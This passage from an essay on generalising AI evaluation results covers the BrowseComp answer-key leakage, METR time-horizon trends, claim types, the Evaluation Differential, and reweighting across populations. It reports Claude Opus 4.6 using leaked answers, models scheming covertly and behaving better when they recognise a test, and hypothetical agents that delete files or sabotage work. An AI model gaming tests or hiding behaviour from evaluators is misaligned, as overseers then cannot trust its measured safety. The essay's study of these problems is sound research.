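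Leaked answers appear to have had little effect on Anthropic's published score. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a better detection program found three more improper solutions in the best single-agent run, and counting them as wrong lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. The program also flagged 11 problems in a multi-agent run. When Anthropic reran those problems with the leaked answers blocked, the agents still solved eight. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic reports that five of 11 remained correct and that its scores also fell by less than a point. These corrections don't include the cases that Anthropic's original program had already caught, so they don't show how much an evaluator with no such program would overstate the score.

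The incident matters more for future use of the test. BrowseComp measures research ability only while the model can't find the answer key or doesn't look for it, and models that are better at research are also better at finding the key. An evaluator who reuses a published test of this kind therefore has to keep blocking new copies of the answers, and a later score may be less valid than an earlier one even though the questions are the same.

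### Changes in the work people give to models

People tend to give a better model harder work. Suppose a model succeeds at 90% of short tasks and 30% of long ones. If 80% of users' requests are short, its overall success rate is 78%. If users come to trust it and the share of short requests falls to 40%, its success rate drops to 54%, even though the model hasn't changed.

Changing the mix of tasks can substantially change a model's results. When METR revised its tasks, it added 73, removed 15 and more than doubled the number that take a person at least eight hours. GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of the November version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR attributes such changes mainly to the tasks and to chance variation between runs. Here the evaluator changed the tasks, but a change in users' requests could affect a model's success rate in the same way.

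Real work can also differ from every version of a benchmark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam derived those estimates from another index of AI capability, so errors in the conversion may explain some of the gap. Even so, a model with a ten-hour benchmark horizon may not be able to handle ten hours of a company's own work.

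### Whether a trend can outlast its scores

METR is best known for its chart of time horizons against release dates. It calculates each horizon by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. That probability is one half when *t* equals *h*.

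The trend could be more durable than the individual horizons, because some errors cancel. If horizons double every *D* months, then *m* months after the start

log₂ *h* = *a* + *m*/*D*

where *a* depends on the starting level. If METR's human testers were slow and every recorded time was twice as long as it should be, every horizon would also double. That adds 1 to *a* and leaves *D* unchanged. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found this pattern when reanalysing the human times. A plausible systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

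The general claim that horizons grow exponentially has held up, but the original estimate of their doubling time is out of date. METR first estimated a doubling time of about seven months, from models released between 2019 and 2025. The longest horizon in March 2025 was about an hour, so at that rate it would have reached about seven hours by November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's report for that month, found horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ.

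Forecasters have also had trouble with this. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra thought this was much too low, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. The 27-hour horizon in November is close to the original forecast, though again on different tasks.

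The 12-hour figure was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 could do most of the tasks, so there were few hard enough to show the limits of its ability, and the estimate depended heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. METR changed the data as a test, so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. This raised its success rate but lowered its estimated horizon from 12 hours to 9. Its occasional failures on easy tasks had made the curve too shallow, which extended it towards longer tasks.

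Longer tasks would solve this problem, but they are expensive to make. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. In METR's revised set, people had been timed completing only 5 of the 31 longest tasks, and the times for the other 26 were estimates.

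Errors that grow with task length are the main statistical threat to the trend, because they don't cancel out. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have used more skilled people for harder tasks. Suppose horizons appear to rise from 1 hour to 16 hours in 16 months, doubling every 4 months. If a typical skilled person would need 32 hours for the tasks measured at 16, horizons have doubled five times instead of four, and the doubling time is 3.2 months.

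A steady doubling time also doesn't mean steady growth in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated how hard 228 tasks were for 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, but outside that range difficulty rose steadily with length. So going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, but they point out that the statistical model doesn't use release dates. The method therefore doesn't imply that the growth will continue.

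AI progress could slow if developers run out of ways to train on tasks that a program can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes such training easier. The METR report also covered work that depends on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed no evaluations that METR's staff found useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues did find improvement on tasks that are hard to score, but a trend in time horizons on software tasks can't establish how fast models will improve on them.

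### Where Gergen's argument applies

Publishing a benchmark can change later results, much as Gergen said publishing psychological findings could. When evaluators publish a test that models fail, developers learn what to improve, and their next models may pass. Developers put more effort into famous benchmarks than obscure ones, just as Gergen expected people to resist well-known theories more. The BrowseComp incident is an even closer parallel because the tested model itself used published information about the test.

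However, Gergen's readers might want to prove a theory wrong, whereas developers usually want high scores. Publication therefore tends to push benchmark scores up, but it could shift social behaviour in either direction.

Publication also leaves the weights of existing models unchanged, so an evaluator who has kept them can repeat the original test, which a psychologist can't do with people. If the old model gets its old score and a new model does better, the finding about the old model was correct and models have improved. Repeating a test is harder if it uses the web, because the web changes, and impossible for outsiders once the developer withdraws the model.

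For the same reason, Cronbach's half-life applies to only some claims about AI. "Grok 4 solved one of 48 private Tier 4 problems in July 2025, with errors in eight attempts" specifies a model, a date and the conditions, so later models can't make it false. "Language models can hardly solve any of these problems" may have been a fair summary that month, but it was no longer true by the time GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38%. Likewise, the poor reviews of AI-designed evaluations in November 2026 will remain a fact about the models METR tested, but "AI can't design useful evaluations" could become false with the next model release.

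## Which general claims survive a change of context

How much a new context can weaken a claim depends on the claim's logical form. Suppose a coding agent deletes files without permission in 2% of test runs. With further experiments, evaluators might make six kinds of claim about it.

| Form | Claim about the agent | What a new context can overturn | Evidence that would protect the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
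| Existence | It can delete files without permission | Nothing, if the recorded case is genuine | A check of the logs for faults in the tools or scoring |
| Bound | Users will see this in at most 2% of runs | The limit, if ordinary use provokes more deletions than the test | Evidence that the test is at least as provocative as ordinary use |
| Prevalence | Users will see this in about 2% of runs | The figure, in either direction | A sample of ordinary use, or rates for each type of task and the mix of tasks |
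| Ranking | It does this less often than a rival agent | The order, if the two agents respond differently to the change | Tests of both agents in several contexts |
| Causal effect | A warning in the prompt halves the rate | The size of the effect, and sometimes its direction | Experiments that measure the likely moderators |
| Mechanism | It mistakes users' files for temporary ones | How much the mechanism matters | Correct predictions of where deletions will and won't occur |

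### Showing that something can happen

One genuine case proves an existence claim (a claim that something has happened at least once), and no later test can disprove it. If an agent deleted files in a test, that remains true even if a company using the agent never sees it delete one. The company has learned only that deletions are rare in its own setting.

A claim that a model can't do something is much easier to overturn than a claim that it can, because it covers every context that nobody has tried. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra left some ARC-AGI-3 problems unsolved on the standard setup but solved them all with an adapted one. To support a claim of inability, evaluators need to have tried the tools, prompts and budget that a determined user would have.

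Evaluators can also misdescribe the capability a model has demonstrated. When Claude Opus 4.6 answered a BrowseComp question from the answer key, it showed that it could find the key, but not that it could do the research. Jo and Wilson (2025) point out in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* that treating a score as evidence of a capability assumes a theory of what being capable means, and they want evaluators to state that theory.

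Douglas Mook's *In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983) argues that critics of psychology experiments that look nothing like ordinary life often attack a generalization the researchers never intended. The researchers may only want to test what a theory predicts for the laboratory, or to show that something can occur, even if it rarely does. Artificial conditions can even strengthen a finding, such as when an effect appears in a setting that should have prevented it.

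Chow (1987), in *Science, Ecological Validity and Experimentation*, adds that the best test of an explanation may look unlike the thing it explains. Suppose a road is wet, and either it has rained or someone has washed the road. Wet streets in a nearby town would resemble the wet road, but someone could have washed those too. Wet leaves at the top of a ten-metre tree look nothing like a road, but they are much better evidence of rain. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's experiment on tool use worked in a similar way. They pasted a program's result into the prompt so that the model needn't call the program. Few users would do this, but it showed that the decision to call the program caused most of the instability on molecule questions.

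Mook's defence doesn't cover claims about frequency. In 2009 Song and Schwarz reported that people thought invented food additives were more harmful if their names were hard to pronounce. Bahník and Vranka later got the same result with the original ten names, but found no such relation with 50 new names that they generated by a standard procedure. The effect can occur, but the original experiments were a poor guide to how often it does.

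The same limit applies to contrived safety tests. Suppose a model sabotages its user's work in 40% of runs of one scenario. That would mean about 400 cases per million conversations if similar situations arise in one in 1,000 conversations, but only about four if they arise in one in 100,000. The test measures only the 40% rate, so evaluators need other evidence about how common the situation is.

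### Bounds and rankings

An upper bound on bad behaviour measured in a test also holds in ordinary use if the test is at least as likely as ordinary use to provoke that behaviour. Evaluators often choose difficult prompts for this reason, but a model that recognises the test may behave better than usual. Suppose a model misbehaves in 4% of ordinary conversations. If difficult prompts triple that rate to 12%, and recognising the test then cuts it to a quarter of that, the measured rate will be 3%. An evaluator who knew only that the prompts were difficult would wrongly treat 3% as an upper bound for ordinary use.

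Testing a model's capabilities under unfavourable conditions gives a lower bound. If a model reaches a certain score with a simple scaffold, it can do at least as well on the same tasks with the best available scaffold, apart from chance and scoring errors.

A ranking survives any change that moves all the models' scores by the same amount. Whether it survives other changes depends on the size of the lead. In Messing's analysis of Terminal-Bench, the interaction between model and scaffold had a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points, so one model's lead over another would vary between scaffolds with a standard deviation of about 3.5 × √2, or 4.9 points. If the variation follows a bell curve, a model that leads by 5 points on average would fall behind with about 16% of new scaffolds, and one that leads by 10 points would fall behind with about 2%. These figures apply only to scaffolds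 like the six in the data, and only if the evaluator knows the average lead exactly.

### When behaviour differs between tests and use

In *The Evaluation Differential*, Vishwarupe and colleagues sort safety claims by how a gap between tests and use would affect them. A claim is stable if the gap leaves its support intact. Existence claims are stable, and so are bounds when the evaluator has verified the direction of the gap. Prevalence claims are usually degraded, because the test result still limits what is plausible in use but no longer gives a reliable figure. A claim that a rate stays within a threshold is inverted if the gap is large enough to push the rate past it. A claim is undetermined if nobody can estimate the gap.

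Their worked example concerns scheming, in which a model covertly works against the people it serves. A model schemes in 5% of test runs, and its developer claims that the rate in use is at most 10%. Other evidence suggests an Evaluation Differential of −20 percentage points. The rate in use is the test rate minus the differential:

0.05 − (−0.20) = 0.25

At 25%, the model breaks the limit. The claim fails if the differential is below 0.05 − 0.10 = −0.05, so the developer had a margin of only 5 points.

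The estimated rate in use and its confidence interval are more useful than the label "inverted", which can exaggerate the problem. A differential of −6 points would put the rate at 11%, which breaks the limit but is far from the opposite of what the test found. A favourable estimate can also be too uncertain to rely on. If the estimated differential is −3 points, the rate in use should be 8%, but a confidence interval from −8 to +2 would allow rates from 3% to 13%.

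The calculation is also partly circular. By definition, an evaluator needs the rate in use to calculate the differential, and an evaluator who already knows that rate does not need the subtraction. The method helps when the differential comes from another source, such as a smaller set of tasks, an earlier version of the model, or an experiment that changes whether the model thinks it is being tested. The evaluator then has to assume that the differential also holds for the model and tasks being evaluated, which is another general claim.

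OpenAI and Apollo Research ran an experiment of this kind, which Vishwarupe and colleagues discuss. Training models against scheming reduced covert behaviour in tests, but it also made the models more aware of their situation. Covert behaviour increased when the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being evaluated and decreased when they introduced such reasoning. At least part of the apparent improvement therefore came from the models recognising that they were being tested. But a model that doesn't reason about tests is not the same as a model in ordinary use, so the experiment doesn't provide a rate of covert behaviour in ordinary use to compare with a limit.

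Vishwarupe and colleagues are less careful about the claim that Claude rarely takes destructive actions while programming. They call it a "candidate" for inversion because Claude's activations suggested that it recognised some of the test runs as tests. Without a comparison of Claude's behaviour in tests and in use, the claim should count as undetermined by their own definition.

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose an audit procedure called TRACE. An auditor writes down the original claim, repeats the test tasks in contexts that resemble ordinary use, and removes suspicious cues one at a time to see which of them change the behaviour. The auditor then publishes the original claim beside a restricted one. Because a developer could pick contexts in which its model does well, they want independent auditors and the institutions that use the model to be able to challenge the choice of contexts.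 So far they have applied TRACE only to incidents that developers had already reported, without running new tests.

### Reweighting results for a new population

Prevalence rates and average effects depend on the mix of people and tasks, so researchers can sometimes recalculate them for a different mix. Suppose an AI writing assistant improves beginners' reports by 0.30 standard deviations and experts' reports by 0.05. In a study where 70% of the participants are beginners, the average effect is

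0.7 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.225

A company with 20% beginners and 80% experts should expect

0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.10

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity: From Do-Calculus to Transportability Across Populations*, work out which causal assumptions permit such a transfer. In their simplest example, researchers run a randomized trial in Los Angeles and want to know the treatment's effect in New York, where people are older. If people of the same age respond in the same way in both cities, then

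P\*(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ P(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) P\*(*z*)

where the sum runs over every age *z*. The outcome is *y*, do(*x*) means that the researchers set the treatment to *x* instead of letting people choose it, and the asterisk marks New York. The age-specific results come from the trial in Los Angeles, and New York needs to supply only the ages of its population.

The company can trust the figure of 0.10 only under three assumptions, each of which can fail. The researchers must have measured the characteristics that change the assistant's effect, they must have studied both beginners and experts, and each group must respond at the company as it did in the study.

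Pearl and Bareinboim show how measuring the wrong characteristic can mislead. Suppose the researchers in Los Angeles record language skill, which is related to age but doesn't affect how people respond to the treatment. If New Yorkers are the same age as people in Los Angeles but learn the skill earlier, the average effect found in Los Angeles applies unchanged, and reweighting by skill introduces an error. If New Yorkers are older, the average needs adjusting. The recorded data can look the same in both cases, so researchers have to know why the populations differ in skill.

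The writing study would have this problem if it recorded job titles instead of expertise. Suppose the company calls 80% of its staff "senior" after a few months, but the whole staff are still beginners. The correct answer is then 0.30. Reweighting by title gives 0.10, which is further from the truth than the original 0.225.

Studying too few people from one group makes the new estimate imprecise. If the study had 1,000 participants and half of them had the assistant, the standard error of the 0.225 estimate would be about 0.063. The new estimate of 0.10 relies mainly on the 300 experts, so its standard error is about 0.094 and the true effect could easily be zero. If the study had included no experts, the researchers could not have produced the new estimate by reweighting.

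It is hardest to check whether people in the same group will respond the same way elsewhere. If the company's experts already had good software and the assistant made their reports slightly worse (an effect of −0.05), the company's average effect would be 0.02 instead of 0.10.

The formula also gives wrong answers if the treatment affects *z*. For example, researchers couldn't treat how often students wrote to Khanmigo as a fixed characteristic like age and reweight the Tennessee trial's results by it, because students could write to Khanmigo only if they had access.

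Reweighting has had discouraging results in psychology. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024), a study of multi-site replication projects, cites an earlier analysis in which differences in participants' measured characteristics explained less than 10% of the discrepancies between sites. AI evaluators may do better when the mix of tasks changes, because they can inspect the tasks directly, but they usually know much less about the users.

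*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) reweights people's ratings of models. It estimates how each model's ratings vary with characteristics such as the rater's age, then uses census data to average the results into a score for the general population. A company whose customers are mostly teenagers would need different weights.

### Effects and mechanisms in new settings

When researchers can't reweight an effect, they may still be able to predict whether it will be positive or negative. Replication Index's *Social-Psychology Textbook Audit* (2019) quotes Mitchell's 2012 analysis of 217 comparisons between laboratory and field results. Large laboratory effects carried over to the field most reliably, probably in part because they can shrink a lot before they disappear. Effects from social psychology changed direction most often, so even a claim about direction needs more support in some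 subjects than others.

A mechanism can keep operating in a new context but make little difference there. On Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's mathematics problems, for example, the decision to call a tool made little difference. Calling a tool more often matters only if the tool makes answers much more accurate. If the claim includes that condition, an evaluator can measure how much the tool helps and then predict where wording will matter.

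Evidence that supports two claims separately may not support combining them. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) examines what justifies joining a claim about a benchmark to a claim about deployment. In Bean and colleagues' medical study, for example, the models' success with complete descriptions didn't show that they could ask patients about missing symptoms, as a good adviser must.

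### Stating the limits in advance

Pearl and Bareinboim observe that researchers like to list threats to generalization, which makes them look prudent, but are reluctant to state the assumptions that would justify generalizing, because explicit assumptions attract criticism. Simons, Shoda and Lindsay (2017), in *Constraints on Generality (COG)*, propose that every empirical psychology paper state such assumptions. Researchers would name the people, materials and procedures to which they expect their result to apply, explain why, and say whether it might depend on the historical period. They would then add that they have no reason to expect it to depend on anything else.

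Simons found that bridge players overestimated how well they would do in each session, though they accurately remembered their past results. In a sample statement, Simons expects the same of people who regularly play other games of skill against the same opponents, but warns that the pattern may occur only in games that also involve luck. A study of chess could test this.

These statements help with the hidden moderator problem. *Constraints on generality statements are needed to define direct replication* (2018) argues that after a replication fails, researchers can interpret any difference in procedure flexibly, so they often can't settle whether the replication was a fair repetition of the original study. A researcher who wrote in advance that the result should hold for all adults can't later blame the failure on the participants' nationality.

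However, the statements are only as good as researchers' knowledge of moderators. Even with theory to guide them, Kuper, Gardiner and colleagues could not predict in which cultures situations would affect behaviour most. Researchers could also protect a weak finding by claiming very little for it. Simons, Shoda and Lindsay hope that editors and reviewers will reward well-supported broader claims. They offer arguments and examples from their own work, but do not test whether the statements improve research.

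AI evaluations often lack a basic record of the test conditions. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines public information on 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks into standard records. Each record shows whether an outsider could repeat the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether scores from different sources are comparable.

Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring measure lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature or the maximum answer length. The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the recommended documentation. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported results. Among the 181 sets of scores that came from several organisations, 51.9% differed by more than 5%. Reuel and colleagues use this threshold for every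 benchmark and do not account for chance, so some of those differences may mean little.

The cards deliberately give no grades or pass marks, which makes them useful for finding gaps. But a complete card can still describe a test that is irrelevant to the reader's situation. For example, a hospital would learn the sampling temperature and the prompt, but not whether the test questions resemble those its patients ask.

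Readers can deal with this by starting from the claim they want to make. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) begins with claims such as "Near-future AI is capable of situational awareness". It then assesses whether each evaluation that might support a claim measures the right property, covers all relevant aspects of that property, and generalises to other settings.

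### Whether restricted claims can support decisions

One objection is that these restrictions make claims too narrow to use. A regulator has to decide whether a company may release a model to millions of people, and knowing that one version behaved well on 500 tasks in March doesn't seem to be enough for that decision.

But a regulator, like the hospital that required a safety score of at least 70, often needs only a bound. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of test runs and the limit is 10%. If comparisons with earlier models and several realistic simulations all found gaps below 3 percentage points, that is reasonable evidence that the model will stay within the limit. A model that misbehaves in 8% of test runs would need much better evidence.

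An existence claim is enough for some decisions. If a model has given working instructions for a dangerous weapon, a developer has good reason to add safeguards without first estimating how many users will ask for such instructions. Failing to find such a case is much weaker evidence for removing safeguards.

Regulators and developers can also limit a model's use to match the evidence. They could allow it only for the tasks and groups already tested, or release it to a small share of users first. If 10,000 conversations from a representative group of early users include no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 0.03%. A small release is useful for finding common, reversible failures, but it would be a bad way to learn about failures that could kill people, and it would probably miss very rare ones.

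Restricted claims have practical drawbacks. Realistic comparisons are expensive, and readers may remember a headline score but forget its conditions. Vishwarupe and colleagues also worry that developers will keep rewording a claim until it passes an audit. They suggest a public registry that links each claim to its evidence and restrictions. Outsiders could then see when a developer has weakened a claim, and reconsider the claim when the model changes.

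The objection is strongest when the claim is undetermined and the possible harm is severe. The same evidence will then lead to opposite decisions under a rule that permits release until someone demonstrates harm and a rule that forbids release until the developer demonstrates safety. Evaluators can't settle which rule is right, and removing the restrictions from their claims would only make the evidence look stronger than it is.
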